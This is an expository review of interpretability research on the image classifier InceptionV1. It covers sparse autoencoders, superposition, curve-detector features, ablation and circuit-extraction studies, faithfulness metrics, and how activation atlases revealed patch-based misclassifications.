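Testing a label such as "whiskers pointing left" requires predicting activations from the words alone, which language models can now do in bulk. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which researchers developed for language models. The first step uses a model to write a description of a feature from examples of what activates it, the second scores the description by how well it predicts activations, and the third combines the scores.

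*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* explains that the two main versions differ in the second step. In OpenAI's 2023 method, whose authors included Cammarata and Goh from the circuits team, a model simulates the activations from the description. In Delphi, a later system, a model predicts only which examples activate the feature, which costs about 150 times less.

Some tools for vision models already turn a neuron's strongest images into text, while others score the images directly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a neuron's example images into points in a space where images with similar meanings lie close together. It uses these points to compute the neuron's "clarity", meaning how easily a person can see a common theme, and its "polysemanticity", meaning whether the examples have several distinct themes. The second measure could identify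 neurons like 4e:55, which the matching task does not flag. But both measures depend on which example images are used, so using only strong examples would again leave out the middle of the range.

A label's score depends heavily on the test. The label "dog head" for the imaginary neuron above is right every time in the matching task and 53% of the time on random pairs, but it finds only 1 in 21 of the photographs that activate the neuron. If one predicts 10 for dog heads and 0 for everything else, the correlation with the real activations is 0.77, which is fairly high given that the label misses 80% of the neuron's output. Rare, strong activations have a large effect on correlation, so a test of the team's labels would also need to report how much of each neuron's output they account for.

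## Reanalysing the network with learned features instead of neurons

A written description could predict every activation of a polysemantic neuron, such as 4e:55, and still be of little use for reading the weights. A single weight between two such neurons covers every pairing of their meanings. In the example that Olah and colleagues gave, two neurons with five meanings each have 25 pairings. The number grows with depth, so a chain of four such neurons, as long as the dog head circuit, allows 625 combinations.

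Such weights can also be misleading. Suppose a layer represents cars by activating neuron A at 0.6 and neuron B at 0.8 for each unit of "car", and a neuron in the next layer has a weight of +0.8 from A and −0.6 from B. Cars have no effect on the later neuron, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, even though both connections look strong. Nobody could see this without knowing which combination of neurons represents cars, and in 2020 the team had no method for finding such combinations. The team hoped that someone would learn to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

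### Why the work on InceptionV1 stopped

According to Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the team left InceptionV1 to work on language models, not because of this obstacle. Amodei runs Anthropic, which he and Olah left OpenAI to found. He writes that they decided then to apply interpretability to language models, an emerging area and the new company's focus, and that they built the basic mathematics and software for it in 2021.

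Soon afterwards, superposition blocked progress on the language models for a while. A few neurons had clear meanings, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of words and concepts. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes polysemantic neurons as an obstacle for the original project too. That project probably ended because the people left, but it would probably have slowed down in the middle layers even if they had stayed.

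Olah later explained why superposition is more common in language models than in vision models. Superposition is more useful when features are rare. Almost any photograph contains many vertical edges, while his own name might come up once in a hundred million words or less. He considered the early layers of vision models the closest thing he knew to a network with very little superposition. That fits his team's coverage figures, which were much higher in early vision than in later layers. It also means that a tool for undoing superposition should add the least in early vision.

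By the time such a tool was available, most of the field had followed the team to language models. Only a few people have reanalysed InceptionV1, mostly in short papers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool is the sparse autoencoder, which adapts an older technique from signal processing. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the network they want to understand. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by a strength f₁, f₂ and so on:

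x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the sum is from the real activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so that each list of activations uses only a few directions. There are usually more directions than neurons. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

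A layer with two neurons could have three learned directions: cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and car (0.6, 0.8). Neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B to dogs and cars, so both are polysemantic. A photograph of a car produces the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild these exactly, either as 5 units of car or as 3 units of cat and 4 of dog. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the car and 0.7 for the cat and dog, so training favors the car.

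A photograph with a cat at strength 3 and a dog at strength 4 would also produce (3, 4), and the answer "car" would then be wrong. The method depends on features being rare enough that such coincidences hardly ever happen. It also depends on two numbers the researcher picks, λ and the number of directions.

### Learned features in early vision

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers. To save compute, she covered only one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b. Each autoencoder processed about five billion activations, taken from ten positions in every ImageNet photograph. She used twice as many directions as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in the next two layers and eight times as many in the two branches, with λ between 0.0000001 and 0.000005. Based on the network's published dimensions, the autoencoders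 have 2,944 directions in total and cover 544 of the five layers' 1,056 neurons.

She also had to repair her copy of the network. A popular version of InceptionV1 for newer software differed slightly from the original in one normalization step, which changed the network's behavior significantly.

Gorton could check her method against the known curve detectors. In 2020 *Curve Detectors* described the ten curve neurons in mixed3b as collectively covering all orientations, although their coverage has gaps. When she tested her features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known neurons. Others, the missing curve detectors of her title, responded at orientations where no single neuron did. The information about these orientations was already in the layer, spread over neurons that nobody had counted as curve detectors.

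Other features came from neurons that had been hard to describe. The team could not assign neuron 44 of conv2d1 to any family. The autoencoder splits it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrast and complex Gabor filters. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. It splits into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both at the same angle.

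Neuron 359 of mixed3b, a double curve detector, is the most interesting case because it split only partially, into two single curve features and a third that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty, λ. The double curve feature grew weaker and the single curve features grew stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on λ, which has no correct value.

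Gorton calls the paper a very early report. She thinks her examples are representative of a general trend but says she doesn't aim to defend this systematically, so the concern about hand-picked examples applies to her features as much as it did to the curve detectors in 2020. To illustrate each feature, though, she sampled examples at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's maximum activation, which is better than showing only the photographs that activate it most.

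In an appendix, she corrects her assumption that each feature would stay within one branch. When she trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, many features were spread across branches. Even the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there. These included curve detectors, as the circuits team's work on branches would suggest. Her original autoencoders must therefore have missed features, even in the layers she covered.

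Later that year, Gorton (2024) tested whether the families of neurons in the 2020 catalog were real in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. She trained a variant of the autoencoder to take the activations for one photograph and predict the activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of it. She then grouped features by how similar they were after the best rotation or reflection. The groups largely matched the families the team had sorted by hand in mixed3b, and were more distinct than those from an ordinary autoencoder. The features also had the expected symmetries, with a line detector's pattern repeating after half a turn and a curve detector's only after a full turn.

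The method had rotation built in, so rotated copies unsurprisingly ended up together. But it didn't require curves, lines and boundaries to form separate groups. Their separation is fairly good evidence that the families reflect the network and not just how people like to sort things.

### The middle and late layers

There is much less published evidence for the layers where the team had described the smallest share of neurons. In a preliminary study of mixed5b, the last layer before the output stage, Gorton found interpretable features in polysemantic neurons. Bozoukov recounts that she also traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. She later described the representations in mixed5b as higher-level and therefore cleaner than those in mixed3b, where an ordinary autoencoder separated the families of features much less clearly.

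Bozoukov studied mixed4a to mixed4e, the five layers with half of the network's neurons. He replaced the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the 32 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero:

f = Top32(W(x − b) + c)

He made this choice partly to avoid dead features, which never activate. In one large autoencoder for a language model, 22 million of the 34 million features were dead. His own had 16 directions for every neuron, or 46,336 over the five layers.

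In mixed4b and mixed4c, he found features for animals that face left or right, or are on one side of the picture. Mixed4d and mixed4e had features for particular kinds of animal, including dog breeds. He also traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to a single animal feature in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white dogs and for dog legs. The first half of this circuit resembles the dog head circuit of 2020, where two mirrored pathways also join.

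The paper describes the feature in the middle of this circuit as detecting animal faces in one passage and animals near the bottom of the picture in another. It may detect both, but nobody could use such a description to set a weight. Bozoukov writes that he gives examples rather than a full taxonomy, for which he recommends automated labeling. He also trained on only the ten positions with the strongest activations in each photograph, about 5% of the 196 positions in these layers, so a feature that is only ever weakly active would probably not appear.

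### One curve feature or many

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the missing curve detectors are separate features. It argues that InceptionV1 has one curve feature, and that ten neurons or several dozen autoencoder directions are just different ways of dividing it. Nick Cammarata, the first author of the original curve articles, is a co-author.

Their method replaces single directions with blocks of directions. Each block D₁, D₂ and so on is a small set of directions, and z₁, z₂ and so on are lists of coordinates within those blocks:

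x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Only the few blocks with the largest coordinates stay active. The size of a block's coordinates measures how strongly the feature is present, and their values show which version of the feature it is, such as the angle of a curve. A direction in an ordinary autoencoder measures only strength, so the autoencoder needs a separate direction for each small range of angles to cover them all.

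When Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 directions, a single block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's output traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into Fourier modes, which are waves with one, two, three or more cycles per turn. The first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance, or 89% together.

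One structure can look like ten separate curve detectors if ten neurons read the same waves with different shifts, because combining waves narrows the range of angles each neuron responds to. A neuron that reads only the first wave has a response proportional to cos θ, where θ is the difference between the curve's angle and the neuron's preferred angle, so it still responds at 87% of its maximum when the curve is 30 degrees off. If the neuron reads equal amounts of the first three waves, its response is proportional to cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ. That falls to 46% of its maximum at 30 degrees and to zero at 45, and it never rises above 2% at larger angles.

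A fractured view describes one quantity as many separate parts. For example, a compass could show its heading with ten lamps, each of which lights up near one angle. A description of every lamp would be correct but would miss that together they show a single heading. Adding 20 more lamps would fill the gaps between angles, but the compass would still measure only its heading.

Fourier analysis can break any signal into waves, so the higher modes could have been noise. A control experiment kept the first mode, replaced the rest of the signal with random noise of equal energy and ran the result through the same block. The second and third modes then each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, so the real ones aren't an accident. They are even larger in the network's raw response, at 26% and 17%, so the block somewhat understates them.

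The test rules out noise, but its Fourier result fits the older description of ten features as well as it fits a single feature. Any ring of ten detectors with narrow, bell-shaped responses would also produce second and third modes, because narrow responses require them.

The better argument for blocks is that they can describe a layer's activations in fewer bits. Choosing one block out of 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same four directions individually out of 400 takes about 30 bits. Fel and colleagues counted the total bits needed, including those for the coordinates and the remaining error, and found that blocks of two to four directions generally needed fewer bits than single directions. However, they made this comparison on DINOv3, not InceptionV1.

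The researchers also tested both methods on artificial data with known features, some of them curved. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each feature, while an ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%. The data had exactly the structure that blocks assume, so this shows that the method works if the assumption is right. The researchers don't think blocks are the universal unit of every network.

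### The unknown number of features

Even if the team described 3,000 of InceptionV1's 5,808 neurons, we can't yet say what share of its features that covers, because nobody knows how many features it has. Gorton and Bozoukov chose their numbers of directions, 2,944 and 46,336, before training began, so neither number measures how many features the network has. For the whole network, a setting of eight directions per neuron would give about 46,000 directions, and 16 would give about 93,000.

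Adding directions until they stop helping can fail to find the right number. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points on a circle, about the simplest continuous feature, and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more directions tiled the circle.

If n directions are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, reconstructing a point halfway between two neighbouring ones takes strengths that add up to 1/cos(180°/n). That is 1.41 for 4 directions, 1.05 for 10 and 1.003 for 40. The reconstruction can be perfect in all three cases, but the penalty on that sum shrinks as directions are added, so an autoencoder with spare capacity will use more and more features to represent the same circle.

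In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a messier version of this in language models. The autoencoders split some parts of a continuous structure more finely than necessary and represented other parts several times. Bhalla and colleagues point out that two training runs can therefore produce different but equally valid lists of features.

The choice of unit can greatly change the measured coverage, even when what a team knows stays the same. In a hypothetical layer of 100 neurons, ten detect curves and the other 90 jointly represent 400 unrelated things. A team that understands only the curves has understood 10% of the neurons. If an autoencoder splits the curves into 40 features, the team has understood 40 of 440 features, or 9%. If a larger autoencoder splits them into 200, the share is 200 of 600, or 33%. If the curves count as one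 block, the share is 1 of 401, or 0.25%.

The true number of features could even be smaller than the number of neurons. A neuron can respond to several things without any superposition if the network has few features but they don't line up with single neurons. For example, two features along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) make both neurons in a pair look polysemantic. The evidence from mixed3b favors more features than neurons if each direction counts as one feature, but counting each block as one could change that.

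Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its models, and that even a small model may have a billion or more. If that guess is right, Anthropic found 3% or less of the model's features.

### Reconstruction error as a measure of what is missing

Reconstruction error seems to avoid the counting problem, because it measures how much of a layer's activity the features leave out, however many there are. Researchers usually report it as the share of variance explained:

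R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the activations)

An R² of 0.9 means that the features account for 90% of the variance. Neither *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* nor Bozoukov's paper reports an R², so even the simplest estimate of how much their autoencoders missed isn't available.

The figure would be useful but easy to misread, because a high R² doesn't require any understanding. For example, a single block with 480 directions could copy all 480 neurons of mixed3b perfectly without explaining them. Fel and colleagues found that R² rises with more blocks, larger blocks and more active blocks, and they concluded that R² alone isn't enough to rank methods. Bhalla and colleagues similarly point out that an autoencoder can rebuild curved features accurately while scattering them over unrelated directions.

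An autoencoder can also have a high R² while missing many rare features. Suppose a layer's variance is 100, and one feature is active at strength 10 in one position out of 10,000. That feature contributes about 10²/10,000 = 0.01 to the variance, or 0.01% of the total. The autoencoder could miss a thousand such features and still reach an R² of 0.9.

The tolerable error depends on the task. When Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of DINOv3 more and more coarsely, classification hardly suffered until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. An autoencoder that leaves out a fifth of the variance also has an R² of 0.8, but it can still explain some classifications wrongly. Rounding spreads small errors over all the activations, whereas a missing feature affects only the photographs that contain it. If the missing feature separates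 two breeds of dog, the explanation for those breeds will be wrong, even though average accuracy over 1,000 categories will barely change.

### Was the 2020 account wrong or incomplete?

The reanalysis contradicts some of what the circuits team wrote. The ten curve detectors don't cover every orientation evenly, and single neurons are often the wrong unit even in early vision, where superposition is supposed to be mild. More seriously, if Fel and colleagues are right, the curve feature is a loop that takes up several directions. That would challenge the team's claim that features correspond to directions, which the team used to deal with polysemantic neurons and which sparse autoencoders depend on.

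However, most of what the team observed has held up. The autoencoders found the known curve detectors again without being given them in advance, and Gorton's crosscoder recovered most of the families. The team had also said from the start that some neurons were polysemantic and that combinations of neurons might be better units. Going from ten neurons to one loop is also a smaller change than the word "fractured" suggests, because the team had already treated the ten neurons as a ring in its equation for the curve family.

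The neurons are also real units of the network's computation, not just an artifact of the analysis. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer's weights connect to neurons rather than blocks. The handwritten curve detectors reproduced the network's response to drawn curves neuron by neuron, and that result still holds even with a better description of the feature.

For early vision, the descriptions of what neurons respond to are better read as right but incomplete, while the theory that each feature is a single direction may well be wrong. For the later layers, the published examples are too few to judge. A more direct test would measure how much of the output of each neuron the team described there comes from the feature that matches its description. If the share were 90% for most of them, the descriptions would remain almost unchanged when the analysis used features instead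 of neurons. If it were 30%, the descriptions of many of the 3,000 neurons would cover only the most visible part of what they do.

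## How much of the classification the explained parts account for

Even a perfect description of a neuron doesn't show whether the neuron affects the category that the network picks. To find out, researchers remove or replace part of the network and see how its answers change. This could also give a figure for behavioral coverage, the share of the network's answers that the explained parts reproduce on their own. Such experiments can establish different things about a part:

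- It is necessary if removing it changes the answer.
- It is sufficient if removing everything else leaves the answer the same.
- It is understood if a person can say what it computes, well enough to predict its output on new images.

Suppose a network has two wheel detectors, and either one is enough to make it label an image "bicycle". Each detector is then sufficient but not necessary, because removing one leaves the other. Someone could establish both facts without learning that the neurons detect wheels.

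### Removing a dog head detector

The simplest intervention is to ablate one neuron. A researcher runs the network on a set of photographs, runs it again with the neuron's activation fixed at zero everywhere in the image, and compares the classifications. Olah reported in his 2020 slides that, in one such test, ablating a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

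The dog head circuit, whose left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other before they join, explains why this should happen. If R and L are the strengths of the right-facing and left-facing evidence, a simplified version of the final neuron computes

head = max(0, R − L) + max(0, L − R)

For a dog facing right, R might be 3 and L 0.5, which gives 2.5. Fixing R at zero leaves only 0.5, so the network barely detects the head. For a dog facing left, the same ablation raises the result from 2.5 to 3, because the right pathway no longer inhibits the left one. The explanation therefore predicts that the ablation will make the network worse at detecting the heads of right-facing dogs and, if anything, slightly better at detecting those of left-facing dogs.

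Olah's slide confirms the prediction for right-facing animals but includes no numbers and nothing about left-facing ones. Mirroring each photograph would have been a good control, since it changes the animal's direction but keeps the same breed, lighting and background. The result is still informative, because Olah and colleagues acknowledged that eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors more directly, without going through either pathway. If these shortcuts were enough on their own, removing the detector would have done no harm.

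### Do selective neurons matter more?

One successful ablation could be another hand-picked example. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested many neurons in three networks, the largest of which was a 50-layer ImageNet classifier. They measured how selective each neuron was for one category:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

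Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average over all the others. A neuron that fires only for goldfish scores 1, and one that fires equally for every category scores 0. Morcos and colleagues then ablated the neurons and found that losing a selective one did no more damage than losing an unselective one. In a smaller network, trained on tiny images in ten categories, the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading.

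By this measure, however, a curve detector whose activation averages 1 for clocks and 0.5 for everything else scores only 0.33. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that they hadn't measured selectivity for features, so their result provides little evidence about most of the neurons the circuits team described.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that an average over all categories hides the damage to individual ones. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 categories totals 73 points, so these two categories account for roughly half of the net loss. For more than half of the neurons in the same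 layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Removing the ten neurons that mattered most to a typical category lowered accuracy on it by more than 40 points, while removing random ones did almost nothing.

The two sets of results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say, and their method is more useful for testing a description, because a bed detector should matter for bedrooms and not for waterfalls. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews earlier work and reports that ablating a selective neuron sometimes hurts a category other than the one it is selective for, and that gains elsewhere can cancel out the loss. It also mentions a 2018 experiment by Ukita, in which removing neurons tuned to particular orientations hurt accuracy more than removing less tuned ones. That experiment is closer to a test of curve detectors, and its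 result is encouraging.

The losses from ablating neurons one at a time can't be added up into a coverage figure. If two wheel detectors are redundant, ablating either one alone causes no loss, although ablating both would cause a large one, so the sum is too low. If neurons only work together, ablating any one of them causes the whole loss, so the sum counts that loss more than once.

### Extracting a circuit automatically

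A sufficiency test instead removes everything outside a circuit. This requires finding the circuit first, which software can now do by scoring each connection, keeping the highest-scoring ones and checking whether the reduced network still performs the task.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, did this for single neurons. Their best score multiplies the activation that a connection carries by its effect on the target neuron:

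score = |a · ∂f/∂a|

Here a is the activation passing through the connection and f is the target neuron's output. A connection with an activation of 2 but an effect of only 0.1 per unit scores 0.2, so the method would drop it before one with an activation of 0.5 and an effect of 1 per unit, which scores 0.5. In four networks, including a version of Inception, small circuits chosen this way reproduced the activations of many neurons well, and did so better than circuits chosen by the size of the weights.

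For one neuron in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, 13 of the 12,864 connections leading to it were enough to closely reproduce its response. A single diagram of these 13 showed that the neuron mainly responds to a magenta dot at the middle right of its patch of the image, although its feature visualization looked far more complicated. This is about as close as automatic extraction has come to an explanation, and it worked because the circuit was tiny and a person then interpreted it. Other neurons quickly lost their original behavior as connections were removed.

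The method also worked on a polysemantic neuron that responds to terrier faces and metal cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit using only the terrier photographs and another using only the cylinder photographs. Each circuit largely kept the response to its own photographs and lost the response to the others. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer connections but diverged in later layers. When the researchers split the same photographs at random, the two circuits were nearly identical. So the neuron combines two computations, as the circuits team had said of its cat and car neuron.

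Hamblin and colleagues also asked what justifies leaving all the other connections to the car detector out of the hand-drawn car circuit in InceptionV1, and how much of the detector's response remains without them.

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe a program that used 100 photographs of cars to find all four neurons of the hand-drawn circuit without being told about them. It also found several more car neurons. This supports the original account of which neurons are involved, but suggests that it was incomplete.

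They then retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combine two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer, and removed circuits from its last three layers. Removing the program's sports car circuit left the network about equally likely to choose any of the categories that include a loafer, so it could still recognize the loafer but not the car. Removing neurons chosen for their large weights had a negligible effect, as did removing random ones.

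This counts against the circuits team's habit of reading the largest weights first. A large weight from a neuron that rarely fires contributes almost nothing, and you can't tell that from the weight alone. However, Rajaram and colleagues tested an automatic rule based only on size, while the circuits team also looked at what each neuron detects. The retrained network was also an unusually easy case, because its categories consisted of known parts.

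### From neurons to whole categories

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They scored each circuit by its substitution accuracy, which measures how well it could replace the original category unit. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score. The overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from under 1% to over 99%.

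Five percent of InceptionV1's weights would be about 350,000, seven times as many as in the curve circuit, which took months to understand. Those weights would cover only one of the 1,000 categories. The extraction identifies which connections to study, but nobody has studied them yet.

The circuits peaked at 188% of the unpruned score with a median of 13.3% of the connections. Andrade and colleagues suspect that the full network uses inhibition to choose between competing categories, and that pruning removes the competition. If so, the circuits leave out the part of the network that distinguishes a husky from an Eskimo dog, which is much of what an explanation of the classification would have to cover.

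A newer method has the same problem more severely. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) repeats the search on many random subsets of the example photographs and keeps only the neurons that nearly every search selects. In ResNet-101, a larger ImageNet classifier, the resulting circuits kept about a third of the channels and scored 95% on their own categories, compared with 78% for the full network. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%.

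These scores come only from photographs of the category in question, so a circuit that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues think their circuits do better than the network because they exclude misleading cues, and their pictures support this to some extent: the circuit for digital watches keeps neurons for dials and drops neurons for hands and wrists. But if the circuits classify 94% of the photographs correctly and the network 7%, they must disagree on at least 87% of them, so the circuits don't explain the network's answers.

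In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, a more recent type of classifier. They gave the removed connections the values from a copy of the photograph with the object painted out, rather than setting them to zero. Keeping fewer than 10% of the connections was then enough for near-perfect accuracy on a category. They also found the connections through which written words mislead a network called CLIP. Suppressing these signals cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about one point. They achieved this impressive control over the network without having to explain what any of the connections compute.

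Other recent work also improves the extraction. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for a separate circuit for each concept in an image, which may be easier to describe than one circuit for a whole category. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit stays reliable under any small enough change to the image. Its demonstrations include a traffic-sign classifier, but Anani and colleagues note that the method only works on small networks. None of these papers tries to explain a classifier's decisions from the pixels to the category in terms a person could check.

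### Reproducing the mistakes

An explanation of a network should also account for its errors. Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits using only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the search did not require the circuits to reproduce any mistakes.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from language models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The circuit identifies who receives something in a sentence with two names. The paper tested the version found by hand and three extracted automatically. When the model predicted the right name, the circuits' predictions matched it 97.3% to 99.5% of the time. When the model predicted the wrong name, they matched it only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time.

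The hand-found circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on a standard measure of faithfulness but failed to reproduce about 85% of the model's errors. Adding back some of the components it had left out raised the share of errors it reproduced on new sentences from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered its agreement on correct answers by 0.41 points. Much of the explanation for the errors therefore lay in components that earlier researchers had reasonably judged unimportant to the task.

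The score also depends on what replaces the removed parts. The same circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors when Zhang and colleagues replaced those parts with average activations, and 40.6% when they used activations from other sentences.

The same gap could easily exist in image classifiers. Suppose a network gets 700 of 1,000 photographs right, and a circuit matches 98% of those answers but only 15% of the 300 wrong ones. Someone who tested the circuit only on the correct answers would report 98% coverage, but the figure for all 1,000 photographs would be 73%.

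### Many circuits for one behavior

Even a circuit that matches every answer might not be the only one that does. Żukowska and colleagues found that repeated searches for the same category produced circuits with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share between 75 and 89. The researchers attribute the differences to real redundancy in the network.

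*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A person could compute this using different steps that always give the same answers, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

In a single network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as simple logical steps. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

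Olah and colleagues noted that the dog head circuit has something in common with XOR because its two pathways inhibit each other, but that doesn't mean it has hundreds of equally good explanations. The team knew what the intermediate neurons respond to, and the ablation had the effect that the explanation predicts. Both facts rule out many alternatives. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several tasks at once, and InceptionV1 has to separate 1,000 categories. But they found more explanations in larger networks, and InceptionV1 is far larger than any they tested.

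If ten different circuits each reproduce 90% of a network's answers, explaining one of them doesn't show that the network normally uses it. So besides testing whether a circuit reproduces the answers, researchers measuring coverage need to ablate it while the rest of the network is running, and check its intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published measurement of how much of InceptionV1's accuracy the described circuits reproduce. The work on handwritten curve neurons comes closest to such a measurement, but the team gave no accuracy figure for them.

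Such a measurement would need a fixed list of neurons and their descriptions, which exists for early vision but would have to be written for the later layers. Researchers could then test the network in three altered forms:

| Change to the network | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Replace the described neurons' activations with those from a random other photograph | Whether the described neurons are necessary |
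| Keep the described neurons and replace all the others in the same way | Whether they are sufficient |
| Replace each described neuron's activation with a value predicted from its description | Whether the descriptions capture what the neurons contribute |

Taking the replacement values from other photographs is safer than using averages. A curve detector outputs zero most of the time, so it may rarely produce its average value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero.

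Only the last row of the table tests understanding, and it is by far the most work. Mixed3b has 480 neurons at 784 positions, or about 376,000 values per photograph, so researchers would have to turn each description into a small program, much as the team did for curves. The last layer before the output would require far fewer predictions, because the network averages each of that layer's 1,024 neurons over all positions before choosing a category. For 1,000 photographs, that is about a million predictions, which a current AI model could make from the written descriptions.

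There is a trap here. If a description says "Siberian husky", the AI model will simply recognize the husky and supply the right answer, using its own knowledge instead of InceptionV1's. Comparing mistakes would expose this, because a better classifier wouldn't confuse the same breeds in the same photographs. The score should therefore measure agreement with the original network, separately for the photographs it gets right and wrong:

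coverage = (D − S) / (100% − S)

D is the agreement using the real descriptions, and S is the agreement after shuffling the descriptions among the neurons of a layer. If D is 64% and S is 10% on the photographs that the network classifies correctly, coverage is 60%. If D is 14.5% and S is 5% on the photographs it misclassifies, coverage is 10%. Descriptions with those scores would mostly capture what is in the photograph, and very little of how InceptionV1 misclassifies it.

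Researchers should also publish the results by category, because an overall average can hide large differences between categories, as the bed detector shows. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per category, so a single photograph can change a category's result by two percentage points. Pooling similar categories, such as dog breeds, would therefore make sense.

Replacing one layer at a time with its descriptions would probably give a much better result than replacing the whole network. If replacing any one of the twelve main layers preserved 90% of the agreement, and the losses multiplied, replacing all twelve would preserve 28%.

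## Tests of whether the tools find faults nobody pointed out

An explanation that covers too little of a network to reproduce its answers might still reveal mistakes nobody was looking for. Members of the circuits team found such mistakes in InceptionV1 and later in CLIP, but these successes don't show how many faults the same methods miss. To measure that, other researchers hid known faults in image classifiers and tested whether interpretability tools helped people find them.

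### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Activation atlases, which map the combinations of neurons that fire together in one layer, revealed the InceptionV1 faults. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how the researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged the activations so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into cells and made a feature visualization of each cell's average activation. They also estimated how much each cell raises the score of each category, so they could look for differences between two similar categories.

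"Activation Atlas" compared "grey whale" with "great white shark" and found a picture on the shark side that resembled a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and pasting in a large one changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan similarly pushed the answer toward "wok", though less strongly. Another comparison suggested that the network recognizes a scuba diver's air tank partly with its detectors for steam locomotives.

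The researchers tested ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant category. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the predicted category about two times in five, or about half the time with the best corner and size for each photograph. The researchers used patches of random noise as a control, to check that the effect didn't come just from covering up the original object.

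This is good evidence that people with only a partial view of a network can predict its behavior on images unlike any it was trained on. The researchers didn't know such patches existed until they saw them in the atlas, and they didn't need to understand every neuron or weight. But they acknowledged that many comparisons turn up no such patches and that some patches have no effect when pasted into an image. They didn't report how many of their predictions failed.

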